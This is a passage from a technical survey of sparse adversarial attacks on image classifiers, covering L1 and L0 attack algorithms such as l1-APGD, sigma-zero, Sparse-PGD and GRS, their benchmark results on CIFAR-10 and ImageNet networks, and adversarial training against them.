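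No single share works best for every network. Croce and Hein tried five shares from 0.1% to 10% on twelve networks, and 1% worked best on eight of them, 3% on three and 0.1% on one. For one network trained against L-infinity attacks, robust accuracy under SLIDE was 14.2% with a share of 1% and 59.4% with a share of 10%. A researcher who tried only 10% would have thought the network fairly robust.

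Their replacement, l1-APGD (auto-projected gradient descent), uses the exact projection and sets three things as it runs:

- **The number of features per step.** The first steps move a fifth of all features, 614 for CIFAR-10, so the search covers a lot of ground quickly. After every 4% of the iterations, the attack resets this number to the L0 count of the best perturbation so far, divided by 1.5.
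- **The step size.** It starts at ε. If the number of features per step has fallen by less than 5% since the last check, the attack divides the step size by 1.5, down to a minimum of ε/10. Otherwise it returns to ε and restarts from the best perturbation found.
- **The radius.** The attack spends 30% of its iterations in a ball of radius 3ε, 30% in one of radius 2ε and the last 40% in the real ball, projecting onto the smaller ball each time. With ε = 12, the radii are 36, 24 and 12.

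The larger radii help because the best perturbations probably lie on the low-dimensional faces of the ball, the corners and edges where few features change. A search confined to the ball can take many iterations to find them. In a larger ball, the same points lie in the interior, so the search can move past them in any direction. By the end of a run, the average step changed about 2ε features, close to the theoretical figure, although the algorithm does not enforce this.

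On eleven of the twelve networks, l1-APGD with 100 iterations left a lower robust accuracy than any competing attack, including EAD, which ran nine times as many iterations. The gap was more than four percentage points on six of those networks.

### l1-AutoAttack and the results at ε = 12

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into l1-AutoAttack. An image counts as robust only if all of them fail:

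- l1-APGD on the cross-entropy loss, with five runs of 100 iterations;
- l1-APGD on a targeted loss that divides one difference between logits by another, so that multiplying all the logits by a constant has no effect, also with five runs;
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack, aimed at each of nine wrong classes;
- Square Attack, a black-box random search that changes square patches and keeps each change that helps, with 5,000 queries.

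The settings are the same for every network, so they need no tuning. Square Attack originally clipped its candidates to the box, which worked poorly with an L1 budget. The new version triples the candidate perturbation and applies the exact projection, which makes the perturbation sparser and more effective.

The table gives robust accuracy in per cent on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Here EAD ran for 9,000 iterations, and SLIDE and l1-APGD each had ten runs of 100 iterations. The names in brackets are the networks' first authors.

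| Attacks used in training | No attack | EAD | SLIDE | l1-APGD | l1-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, from l1-APGD | 87.1 | 63.3 | 65.9 | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| L1, L2 and L-infinity (Maini) | 82.1 | 50.1 | 51.7 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| L2 (Augustin) | 91.1 | 46.0 | 41.5 | 31.1 | 31.0 |
| L2 (Engstrom) | 91.5 | 36.4 | 30.6 | 27.0 | 26.9 |
| L-infinity (Engstrom) | 88.7 | 12.5 | 8.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| L-infinity (Xiao) | 79.4 | 34.4 | 22.5 | 27.2 | 16.9 |

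On most networks, the other two attacks add almost nothing to l1-APGD. The network in the last row is an exception because its gradients give misleading directions, a problem known as gradient obfuscation. FAB reduced its accuracy only to 78.6%, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 20.2%.

Under l1-AutoAttack, some networks had far lower L1 robust accuracy than the papers that introduced them had reported. One network's accuracy fell from 59.6% to 7.6%. Another's fell from 81.2% to 15.1%, though Croce and Hein tested a version they had retrained because the network's creators could not share the original.

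To check their own ensemble, l1-AutoAttack, they pooled five other attacks, using more than twice the total computation, and kept the best result for each image. The pool did better than l1-AutoAttack on four of the twelve networks, but never by more than 0.7 points. One of the four was the network they had trained with l1-APGD, where robust accuracy was 59.7% under the pool and 60.3% under l1-AutoAttack. They suspect that the training had slightly overfitted this network to l1-APGD.

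### A 2026 re-evaluation

A later comparison largely confirmed the 2021 figures. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, built new ensembles from minimum-norm attacks and compared them with l1-AutoAttack on 30 networks. At ε = 12 on CIFAR-10, their largest ensemble reduced the Augustin network's robust accuracy to 29.2%, compared with 31.0% under AutoAttack. The ensemble was weaker on Engstrom's L2-trained network, where robust accuracy was 27.1%, compared with 26.2% under AutoAttack on the same images. On Engstrom's L-infinity-trained network, it was 4.7% under both attacks. For a newer network trained only against L1 attacks, it was 51.7% under the ensemble and 52.0% under AutoAttack.

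On the 13 networks not used to build the ensembles, the largest ensemble matched or beat l1-AutoAttack in ten cases, with an average gain of 0.6 points across all 13. It used 12,000 forward and backward passes per image, while AutoAttack used at most about 3,700 because it stops on an image once an attack succeeds. The small gain suggests that gradient attacks of this kind can find few further adversarial examples at this L1 budget, though a different kind of attack might still do better.

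Three quarters of those 12,000 passes go to a version of l1-APGD that searches for the smallest successful perturbation. It shrinks its radius after a success and expands it after a failure, but keeps the sparse steps and the exact projection. Most of the rest go to an attack based on proximal steps.

Scionis and colleagues also object to ranking networks at a single ε, because one network can be more robust to small perturbations and another to large ones. They plot robust accuracy against ε and score each network by the area under its curve. With L1 perturbations on ImageNet, one network has 36.1% robust accuracy at the usual budget of 40 and another has 35.7%, but the second has the larger area. Their ensembles contain only white-box gradient attacks, so they could badly overestimate the robustness of a network with obfuscated gradients. For such networks, l1-AutoAttack is safer because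 it includes Square Attack.

### Norms between L1 and L2

A budget can also limit an Lp norm with p between 1 and 2. These norms have no cheap projection, so Boreiko and colleagues use the Frank–Wolfe method, which needs none. Each iteration approximates the objective as linear, finds the best point s in the ball and the box together, and moves from x to (1 − a)x + as, for some a between 0 and 1. The allowed region is convex, so this average always stays inside it. Relative to the original image, the point s changes feature i by

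sign(wᵢ) · min{ zᵢ, (|wᵢ|/(pμ))^(1/(p−1)) },

where wᵢ is the derivative, zᵢ the room and μ a number chosen to meet the budget. Their version, Auto-Frank-Wolfe, sets a = M/(2 + √k) at iteration k and adapts M, which is at most 2, during the run. In their tests it matched or beat hand-tuned schedules for a. They developed it for visual counterfactual explanations with p = 1.5.

Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, used the same algorithm to test how p affects the perturbations. They wanted measures of sparsity that disregard tiny changes, so they chose two that depend on how unevenly the total change is distributed. Let c₁ ≤ … ≤ c_N be the absolute changes in ascending order. Then

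Gini = 1 − 2 Σ (c_k/‖c‖₁) · (N − k + ½)/N,

Hoyer = (√N − ‖c‖₁/‖c‖₂)/(√N − 1).

The Hoyer and Gini measures are both 0 when all N features change equally. When only one feature changes, Hoyer is 1 and Gini is 1 − 1/N. The first section compared two perturbations of a 100-pixel image. The spread-out one scores 0 on both measures. The concentrated one, which changes one pixel by 0.6 and another by 0.2, scores 0.985 on Gini and 0.971 on Hoyer. Changing the other 98 pixels by 0.0001 would raise the L0 count from 2 to 100 but lower Gini only to 0.973 and Hoyer only to 0.969. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) applies the Hoyer measure to differences between image representations instead of pixels.

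Duhme and colleagues attacked five convolutional networks and four transformers on four image datasets. They varied p from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05 and also tested p = 1.01, using l1-APGD at p = 1 and Auto-Frank-Wolfe for all other values. To make the attacks equally effective, they set ε for each combination so that accuracy fell to a third of its normal value. They also measured smoothness in three ways, for example by how little a perturbation changes when blurred. They then rescaled every measure from 0 to 1 and chose the p with the highest minimum score.

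The best values of p mostly lay between 1.3 and 1.5. They clustered around 1.3 for convolutional networks, while those for transformers tended towards 1.4 to 1.5 and varied more. Smoothness stopped improving at about p = 1.4, and sparsity fell most steeply between 1.4 and 1.8. This preference depends on wanting smooth perturbations as well as sparse ones, and on weighting the rescaled measures equally. The results don't support using p = 1.4 when the goal is to change as few features as possible.

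More surprisingly, both sparsity measures peaked near p = 1.3 instead of at p = 1. Part of the reason is the change of algorithm. For an image with 3,072 values, the L1 norm of a perturbation exceeds its L1.01 norm by at most about 8%, yet the measures jumped between p = 1 and p = 1.01. By the L0 count, l1-APGD changed more pixels than Auto-Frank-Wolfe at p = 1.01 on most architectures. (One sentence in the paper ranks the two the other way round, against its own main results.)

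Duhme and colleagues attribute the jump to a closed-form solution in l1-APGD, but l1-APGD is also an iterative search. The jump more likely comes from how each algorithm spreads its steps across features. The first steps of l1-APGD move a fifth of all features. At p = 1.01 the exponent in the Frank–Wolfe step is 100, so, ignoring box limits, a feature with 90% of the largest derivative moves less than 0.003% as far as the feature with the largest. Many such changes are so small that rounding the pixel values can erase them, leaving exact zeros that the norm itself does not produce.

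The type of network also mattered. Against the transformers, attacks with p near 1 changed a large share of the pixels, and when the transformers had been adversarially trained, the attacks had to change almost the whole image.

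## Where a small L1 norm and few changed features come apart

Suppose a linear model's score is 3x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ plus a constant, and the label changes once the score falls by 1.8. Features 1 and 2 can each fall by at most 0.3, and feature 3 by at most 0.9. The perturbation with the smallest L1 norm lowers features 1 and 2 by 0.3 each, for an L1 norm of 0.6. The perturbation that changes the fewest features lowers only feature 3, by 0.9.

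The two answers differ because minimising the L1 norm means changing the features with the largest weights, which lower the score most per unit of change. Minimising the L0 count means changing the features that can lower the score most in total, which depends on the weight times the available room. This product is 0.9 for features 1 and 2, and 1.8 for feature 3. Without the caps, lowering feature 1 by 0.6 would minimise both measures.

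Tuning the penalty weight λ doesn't help. If the loss is the remaining distance to the boundary, every λ small enough to change the label gives the two-feature solution.

### What the L1 norm relaxes

*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) describes the L1 budget as the tightest convex hull of the L0 budget, meaning the smallest convex set that contains it. This is true only if the size of each change is also limited. If changes can be any size, averages of one-feature perturbations cover the whole space. If every change must lie between −1 and 1, the convex hull of the perturbations that change at most k features is the set of perturbations within those limits whose L1 norm is at most k.

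Real features differ in how far they can change. The tightest convex relaxation then divides each change δᵢ by zᵢ, the most that feature can change in that direction, and requires Σ|δᵢ|/zᵢ ≤ k. In the example, lowering features 1 and 2 to their limits gives a weighted norm of 2, and lowering feature 3 to its limit gives 1, so minimising the weighted norm gives the one-feature solution. For any linear score, this method picks features in order of their largest possible contribution, which also minimises the number of features changed.

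The plain L1 norm still gives a lower bound on the number of changed values. No pixel value can change by more than 1, so the L1 norm of a perturbation never exceeds its L0 count. If the smallest L1 norm that changes a label is 4.2, at least five values have to change. An attack can't prove that 4.2 is the smallest, because a better attack might find a smaller norm. The L1 norm gives no useful upper bound on the count. On CIFAR-10, the usual L1 budget of 12 lets an attacker change 3,060 of the 3,072 colour values by one grey level each.

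In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) tested how much L1 attacks rely on large changes to a few values. They fixed the L1 budget (4 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 20 on ImageNet) and capped the change to any single value. They ran l1-APGD, SLIDE and a minimum-norm attack with a range of caps, and recorded the tightest cap at which each attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success rate.

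In all 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset without adversarial training, that cap was 32/255 or lower. The median attack kept 97% of its success, while its largest change fell by 80% and its effective support nearly tripled. Effective support is (‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂)², the same ratio that gave a lower bound on the number of changed values in the EAD results. In the most extreme case, l1-APGD on a CIFAR-100 network succeeded slightly more often with a cap of 2/255 than with no cap (98.3% compared with 97.4%), and its effective support was eleven times larger. Every perturbation allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the higher success rate reflects imperfect optimisation, as Shirian and colleagues point out.

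The attacks had to stay within the cap throughout the search. Clipping perturbations after the search lowered the success rate by up to 88 percentage points. How much the cap weakened the attacks varied more among adversarially trained models. For ordinary networks, though, successful perturbations with similar L1 norms can be concentrated in a few features or spread over many, and which kind an attack returns depends heavily on its algorithm.

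### Why recovery theorems don't carry over

Compressed sensing theory gives conditions under which the solution with the smallest L1 norm is also the sparsest. The goal is to recover an unknown sparse vector δ from b = Aδ, where each row of the matrix A is one measurement. If A nearly preserves the length of every sufficiently sparse vector, then among all vectors that fit the measurements, the true δ has both the smallest L1 norm and the fewest nonzero entries.

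An attack on a classifier doesn't meet these conditions, and it has no true perturbation to recover. To change a linear model's label, a perturbation must satisfy one inequality, which corresponds to a matrix with a single row w. Such a matrix can't preserve the lengths of sparse vectors. For example, raising feature 1 by w₂ and lowering feature 2 by w₁ changes two features but leaves the score unchanged.

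Another problem is that a network's gradients change as the input moves. Even at a fixed input, a CIFAR-10 classifier has only ten logits, so the matrix of their gradients has ten rows for 3,072 features. The theorems don't establish which of the many successful perturbations an L1 search will find, or how close it will come to changing the fewest possible features.

### Why the exact count is hard to minimise

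For a single linear score, sorting is enough to find the fewest changes. For multilayer networks with yes-or-no features, *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that deciding whether changing at most k features can change the output is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the network. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) finds a similar gap between linear models and multilayer networks when the question is how many features can change without altering the output.

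The proof uses the vertex cover problem, which asks for the smallest set of points in a graph that includes at least one endpoint of every edge. A small network illustrates the connection. It has one input feature per point, all starting at 0, and one hidden unit per edge, which outputs max(0, 1 − x_u − x_v) for an edge joining points u and v. If the label changes once the hidden outputs sum to zero, changing it requires changing at least one endpoint of every edge. The smallest set of features that can change the label is therefore a smallest vertex cover.

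For a triangle, changing the fewest features means raising two of them to 1, for an L1 norm of 2. Raising all three to 0.5 gives the smallest L1 norm, 1.5. No feature reaches its limit here, and all have equal room to change, so dividing each change by that room makes no difference. The sum of the hidden outputs is also a convex function of the input. The L1 norm and the number of changed features can therefore disagree even in a convex problem with no binding box constraint.

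NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and the problem may be easier for photograph classifiers. But checking every option is infeasible because there are about 5 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 pixels from a CIFAR-10 image. Practical attacks therefore try to change few pixels, without any guarantee of finding the smallest number.

### Hard-thresholding

One approach is to put the count itself in the objective. For a single feature, the problem becomes

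minimise ½(d − a)² + λ · (1 if d ≠ 0, otherwise 0).

Leaving the feature unchanged gives an objective value of a²/2. Any nonzero change d gives λ plus the quadratic term, which is zero at d = a. The best change is therefore a if |a| > √(2λ) and zero if |a| is smaller, a rule called hard-thresholding. In a proximal gradient method with step size η, the cut-off is √(2ηλ).

If both rules have a cut-off of 0.5, soft-thresholding reduces 0.6 to 0.1, while hard-thresholding leaves it at 0.6. But hard-thresholding is discontinuous. A value of 0.499 becomes zero and a value of 0.501 stays as it is, so a tiny error in the gradient can determine whether a feature changes.

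The earlier two-feature example shows both the benefit and a new difficulty. With λ = 1 and η = 1/3, the first gradient step gives (1, 0.4), and the cut-off of 0.82 sets feature 2 to 0. Later steps raise feature 1 to 1.33, 1.44 and eventually 1.5, the best value when only that feature changes, whereas ISTA stopped at 1.

With η = 0.2, however, the first gradient step gives (0.6, 0.24). Both values are below the cut-off of 0.63, so the search never leaves the original input. An unchanged feature stays unchanged whenever its derivative is at most √(2λ/η) in size, and this limit rises as the step size falls. The step size cancels out of the stationarity conditions under an L1 penalty but not under an L0 penalty. This is because the original input is a local minimum under L0 for every positive λ, since a tiny change adds the full λ to the penalty and barely reduces the loss.

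Limiting the number of changed pixels to k avoids having to choose λ. Croce and Hein, in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019), derive the exact projection onto the set of changes that satisfy both this limit and the box constraint. For each pixel, the projection clips the proposed change v to the allowed range, giving c, and computes the gain v² − (v − c)², summed over the colour channels. It then keeps the clipped changes for the k pixels with the largest gains. For example, if two grey pixels have proposed changes of 1.0 and 0.7, but the first can move by only 0.2 while the second can move the full 0.7, their gains are 0.36 and 0.49. With k = 1, the projection keeps the second.

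Their attack PGD₀ alternates gradient steps with this projection. It is fast but can get stuck on its early choice of pixels, because a pixel already in the support keeps its accumulated change, while a pixel outside must change enough in a single step to replace one inside.

Croce and Hein also introduced CornerSearch, which uses no gradients. It tries each pixel of a colour image at the eight extreme colours, ranks these changes by their effect on the logits, then tests random combinations that favour the highest-ranked changes. On one CIFAR-10 network, it changed a median of 2 pixels, compared with 12 for SparseFool, which minimises the L1 norm. On larger photographs, the medians were 50 for CornerSearch and 101 for SparseFool, but CornerSearch took about 55 times as long and failed on 7% of the images.

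### Counting a pixel once

Soft-thresholding and hard-thresholding treat every number separately unless told otherwise. A colour pixel has three, and a penalty on separate values has no reason to prefer changing all three in one pixel over changing one in each of three pixels. A group penalty fixes this by adding up the L2 norms of the pixels' changes:

λ Σ_G ‖δ_G‖₂,

where δ_G holds the three changes to pixel G. This acts as an L1 penalty on the lengths of the pixels' changes. For a given length, the best change points in the same direction as the value v_G after the gradient step, so only its length remains to be found. That is the one-feature problem again, and the solution is group soft-thresholding:

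δ_G = v_G · max(1 − τ/‖v_G‖₂, 0), with τ = ηλ.

If v_G = (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) and τ = 0.35, ordinary soft-thresholding sets all three changes to zero. The group version still changes each channel by about 0.1, because the group's L2 norm, 0.52, exceeds τ. It either leaves all of a pixel's channels unchanged or allows them all to change. Clipping afterwards generally no longer gives the exact step, because reducing one channel changes the norm that determines how much the others shrink.

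Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, apply the same grouping to a smooth version of the L0 count. Their attack, ATOS, penalises

Σ_G (1 − exp(−‖δ_G‖₂²/(2σ²))).

When σ is small, each group whose change is well above σ in length adds almost 1. With σ = 0.1, a change of length 0.3 adds 0.99, and a change of length 0.01 adds 0.005. When σ is large, the penalty is convex and behaves like the squared L2 norm. ATOS starts from a large σ and typically halves it after every 200 iterations, so the perturbation starts dense and gradually becomes sparse. At the end, ATOS rounds the image to 256 brightness levels, which turns tiny changes into exact zeros. If the rounded image does not fool the network, ATOS raises the weight on the loss and starts again.

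The choice of group affects the result, as these untargeted attacks show:

| Network | Group | Changed pixels | Changed colour values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small CIFAR-10 network | Single value | 10 | 14 |
| Small CIFAR-10 network | Whole pixel | 6 | 18 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | Single value | 131 | 141 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | Whole pixel | 98 | 256 |

Each version does better on the unit it penalises. ATOS can also use overlapping square windows as groups. Neighbouring pixels share many windows, so changing them together adds less to the penalty than changing scattered pixels. The perturbation therefore forms compact patches. These patches require changing more pixels. On ResNet-152, ATOS changed 666 pixels with windows and 98 without them.

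All the ATOS versions in these tests succeeded on every image, but they didn't always change the fewest pixels. On a vision transformer, the pixel version of ATOS changed 211 pixels, while an older attack with a non-convex penalty on single values changed 142 and succeeded on 99.9% of images.

### σ-zero

σ-zero, the attack by Cinà and colleagues, also replaces the count of changed features with a smooth function, the sum of δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + σ) from the first section. It keeps σ fixed at 0.001 and uses a moving cut-off to produce exact zeros.

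The loss is the margin while the image is still correctly classified, and zero once it is misclassified. The objective adds the smooth count divided by the number of features. Starting from no change, each iteration does the following:

1. Compute the gradient of the objective and divide it by its largest absolute entry.
2. Take a step of size η against this gradient and clip the image to the valid range. The step size starts at 1 and declines over the run.
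3. Set every change smaller than the cut-off τ to zero. The cut-off starts at 0.3.
4. If the network now misclassifies the image, raise τ by 0.01η. If not, lower it by the same amount.
5. Save the perturbation if it succeeds with fewer changes than any before it.

On the first iteration, this removes every feature whose derivative is less than 30% of the largest. After a success, only the penalty acts, as in EAD. Here the penalty is more than a thousand times as steep at a change of 0.02 as at 0.5, so it pushes small changes towards zero and barely affects large ones, whereas an L1 penalty would push both equally hard.

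When Cinà and colleagues removed the cut-off, the attack changed every feature by a small amount. The cut-off in step 3 works like hard-thresholding because it doesn't shrink the changes it keeps, but the attack's success, rather than a penalty weight, sets its level.

The table gives the median number of changed values. It extends the earlier comparison with EAD to four other networks and adds two attacks, FMN and BB, that are designed to work with several norms. FMN adjusts its budget during the run, and BB starts from a misclassified image and follows the decision boundary back towards the original.

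| Network | EAD | FMN | BB | σ-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained against L2 attacks | 360 | 33 | 17 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L1 attacks (2023) | 768 | 34 | 22 | 20 |
| ImageNet, trained against L-infinity attacks (ResNet-50) | 42 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| ImageNet, trained against L-infinity attacks (transformer) | 572 | 58 | 31 | 23 |

Most of σ-zero's improvement over EAD comes from trying to minimize the number of changed values, since FMN and BB also do this and achieve much of the same improvement. σ-zero's advantage over BB is mainly speed. On the last network, it took about 6 seconds per image, compared with 178 for BB. SparseFool did poorly, changing a median of 3,070 values on the first network, almost the whole image. All these counts treat each colour value separately, so they aren't comparable with the pixel counts for CornerSearch.

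### Scores at a fixed number of pixels

To compute robust accuracy for sparse attacks, researchers usually let the attack change up to k pixels, each to any colour. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) counts a pixel as changed if any of its channels changes. It writes the perturbation as δ = p ⊙ m, where p holds the colour changes and the mask m is 1 at k chosen pixels and 0 elsewhere.

The mask is discrete, so Sparse-PGD gives every pixel a continuous score and sets the mask to 1 for the k highest. Each iteration updates the scores using a gradient that ignores the selection step, which has no useful derivative. It also moves the colour changes by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, then clips them to the box. If the attack hasn't succeeded and the mask hasn't changed for three iterations, Sparse-PGD draws new random scores.

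The attack has two versions that update p differently. The projected version updates only the pixels in the current mask, so it makes better use of them. The unprojected version updates all pixels, so it explores more widely, and a pixel that enters the mask later may already have a useful colour.

Sparse-RS uses no gradients. It starts from k random pixels with random extreme colours, then repeatedly swaps some of them for others and keeps each swap only if the loss improves. *Sparse-RS* (2020) explains that random search suits a limit on the number of pixels because it only has to generate candidates that satisfy the limit, whereas a gradient method needs a continuous set to move through.

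Zhong and Liu combine the two versions of Sparse-PGD with Sparse-RS in sparse-AutoAttack. The three attacks run in sequence, each for up to 10,000 iterations and only on the images that the earlier ones failed to fool. An image counts as robust only if all three attacks fail.

Combining the attacks matters because each misses adversarial examples that another finds. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares them on an existing CIFAR-10 network trained against Sparse-PGD. With 20 pixels changed, the network's robust accuracy was at least 80% under either version of Sparse-PGD but 61% under Sparse-RS. On an ImageNet transformer with 50 pixels changed, Sparse-RS was the weaker attack, leaving robust accuracy at 40%, compared with 30.5% under projected Sparse-PGD. Robust accuracy measured with only one of these attacks can therefore be far too high, and even the combined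 score is only an upper bound.

Robustness scores at 20 pixels and at an L1 budget of 12 also measure different things, so a network can do well on one and badly on the other. Twenty pixels contain 60 colour values, whose changes can add up to much more than 12. The L1 budget allows tiny changes across the whole image, which a 20-pixel budget does not.

### Why one pixel can defeat the gradient

A gradient predicts the effect of a small change, but sparse attacks make large ones. Suppose the margin changes by −2v + 3v² when a grey pixel rises by v. The slope at v = 0 is −2, so the gradient predicts that raising the pixel by 1 lowers the margin by 2, but the margin actually rises by 1. If the pixel rises by only 0.1, the predicted change of −0.20 is close to the true change of −0.17.

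*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* gives a general bound. Let g be the gradient of the margin with respect to one pixel's channels, and let M limit how fast that gradient changes as the pixel changes. If the pixel changes by v, the error of the prediction satisfies

|Δm − gᵀv| ≤ (M/2)‖v‖₂² ≤ MC/2,

where C is the number of channels. The first inequality comes from integrating the change in the gradient along the path, and the second holds because no channel moves by more than 1. The gradient thus guarantees that changing the pixel lowers the margin only if it predicts a fall of more than MC/2. If each channel changes by 8/255, a common L-infinity budget, the bound on one pixel's error is about a thousand times smaller.

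The preprint measured the size of these errors by stopping a search shortly before its thousandth step and changing each unused pixel in turn to the extreme colour indicated by the gradient. The correlation between the predicted and true changes in the margin was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, and −0.21 to 0.04 on five ImageNet networks. On two CIFAR-10 networks trained against sparse attacks, it was −0.29 and −0.13, and the gradient's ranking of pixels was worse than a random one.

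The gradient was more useful for choosing which changed pixels to restore than for choosing new pixels to change. On the four robust ImageNet networks, the rank correlation between predicted and true effects was 0.63 to 0.65 for restoring pixels and 0.06 to 0.12 for changing new ones. The sign of the gradient also helped in choosing a new pixel's colour. On the nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, the colour it indicated was the best of the eight extreme colours in 26% to 36% of cases, compared with 12.5% by chance.

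### Letting the loss decide

Gradient-guided random search (GRS), the attack proposed in the same preprint, uses the gradient only to suggest swaps. It holds a set of k changed pixels and repeats these steps:

1. Draw new pixels at random, with a mild preference for those whose change the gradient predicts will lower the margin most.
2. Draw the same number of pixels to restore, with a stronger preference for those that the gradient judges least useful.
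3. Give each new pixel the extreme colour that the gradient favours.
4. Run the network on the result and accept the swap only if the margin falls.

After rejecting a swap, the search doesn't propose the same pixels again until it has accepted another swap. The two preferences differ in strength because the gradient is a more reliable guide to which pixels to restore.

The main comparison covered 18 settings, 13 on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet. GRS was significantly stronger than sparse-AutoAttack in eight settings and significantly weaker in one, and the two did not differ significantly in the other nine. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent for five of the 18 settings, and lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The Sparse-PGD column shows results for the better of that attack's two versions.

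| Network | Pixels | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | sparse-AutoAttack | GRS | σ-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained against L-infinity attacks (Gowal) | 20 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 4.6 | 23.3 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L2 attacks (Sehwag) | 20 | 5.8 | 10.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 26.9 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against Sparse-PGD (sTRADES) | 20 | 80.5 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 58.0 | 85.8 |
| ImageNet, standard ResNet-50 | 50 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 5.7 |
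| ImageNet, transformer (XCiT) | 50 | 30.5 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 | 37.2 |

GRS also needs less computation. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, its 10,000 steps take the equivalent of 30,000 forward passes per image, compared with up to 70,000 for sparse-AutoAttack. Most of the attack's strength comes from step 4, since a version that accepted every swap left robust accuracy 9 to 29 percentage points higher.

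Combining GRS with sparse-AutoAttack lowered the scores further, to 56.3% on the sTRADES network, so neither attack alone finds every adversarial example within the budget. The preprint doesn't explain why GRS beats Sparse-RS on that network, even though the gradient's individual predictions are misleading there and only GRS uses them.

Cinà and colleagues found that σ-zero outperformed Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS in 17 of 18 configurations, but they counted colour values instead of pixels and used 1,000 iterations instead of 10,000. These differences may explain why σ-zero scored poorly here. An attack that minimises the number of changed values may spread them over more pixels than necessary, which hurts its score when the budget counts pixels. Longer runs also give random search more time to improve.

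### What this means for L1 searches

An L1 search can miss the sparsest perturbation because of its objective or because of its gradient steps. The objective is the cause in the opening example, since even the exact L1 solution changes two features when one would be enough. The gradient steps can fail even when the sparsest perturbation minimises the objective. Suppose raising a black pixel by v changes the margin by 0.5v − 2v². The full change, v = 1, lowers the margin by 1.5, so with λ = 1 it also lowers the penalised objective. But the slope at zero is positive and the pixel can't get darker, so ISTA started from the original image leaves it unchanged. A search that tests the full change would find it.

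*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* groups EAD and l1-APGD with the methods that rely on the gradient for such large changes, but doesn't test either one. Its measurements therefore give a reason to expect L1 attacks to miss sparse perturbations, but they don't show how often this happens. Iterative attacks also recompute the gradient as a pixel changes, which corrects some of the errors in a single prediction.

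An L1 solution can still be a useful starting point for finding a smaller set of changed features, as long as the search checks candidates by running the model. Restoring features one at a time isn't enough, because in the opening example, restoring either feature 1 or feature 2 brings back the original label. But changing feature 3 instead of feature 1 keeps the new label, and the search can then restore feature 2 as well, leaving only feature 3 changed.

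## Training and certifying classifiers against sparse changes

Developers can use attacks to make a classifier harder to fool. Adversarial training runs an attack on each batch of training images, then updates the weights on the altered images while keeping the correct labels. The aim is to find weights θ that solve

minimise over θ: Σᵢ max L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ), where each maximum is over all δᵢ within the budget ε.

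Here L is the training loss and yᵢ is the correct label of image xᵢ. The inner maximum finds the worst perturbation of each image, and the outer minimum trains the classifier on those perturbations. For a network, an attack can only approximate the inner maximum. Tramèr and Boneh note that training on weak attacks gives no robustness, while strong optimisation attacks take too much computation to run at every update.

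### What an L1 attacker does to a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, the inner maximum has an exact formula. Let the score be wᵀx + b and the label y be +1 or −1, so that the margin y(wᵀx + b) is positive when the classifier is right. A perturbation changes the margin by y·wᵀδ. Because the dual of the L1 norm is the L-infinity norm, an attacker with an L1 budget of ε can lower the margin by at most ε · maxᵢ|wᵢ|, and does so by spending the whole budget on the feature with the largest weight. If ℓ is a loss that falls as the margin rises, adversarial training becomes

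minimise over w and b: Σⱼ ℓ(mⱼ − ε · maxᵢ|wᵢ|),

where mⱼ is the margin on training example j. (If the box constraint stops that feature from moving far enough, the attacker does less damage than this.)

Only the largest weight affects the attacker's power, so the defence is to spread reliance over many features. Suppose three features carry the same information and all equal 0.5 for some input, within a valid range of 0 to 1. Two classifiers with b = 0 both give this input a score of 1.5, but they differ in what it takes to reach the decision boundary at zero:

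| Weights | Smallest L1 norm | Fewest features changed | Smallest L-infinity norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.5 |

Spreading the weights triples the L1 distance to the boundary but doesn't help against an L-infinity attacker, who lowers the margin by ε · Σ|wᵢ|. Training against that attacker penalises the sum of the absolute weights, as the lasso does, and so favours relying on few features. This conflict may partly explain why networks trained only against L-infinity attacks did so badly at an L1 budget of 12, though a network's gradients vary from input to input, so the linear formula holds only approximately. Spreading the weights also leads to more mistakes on unaltered inputs when the other features are less reliable.

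### Catastrophic overfitting

Early attempts to train networks against L1 attacks mostly failed. Croce and Hein cite one group's network, trained with an L1 version of PGD, whose robust accuracy was below 8% at ε = 12 on CIFAR-10. They reproduced the failure by training on SLIDE, which moves a fixed share of the features at each step. With ten steps and a share of 1%, the network at first resisted both SLIDE and a much stronger attack, l1-APGD with 100 iterations. Around the 4,000th training iteration, its accuracy under l1-APGD fell close to zero, while its accuracy under SLIDE stayed high.

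In catastrophic overfitting, a network resists the attack used in training, even on new images, but has almost no resistance to a stronger one. Researchers had described this for L-infinity training with one-step attacks, but with an L1 budget it happened even with a ten-step attack.

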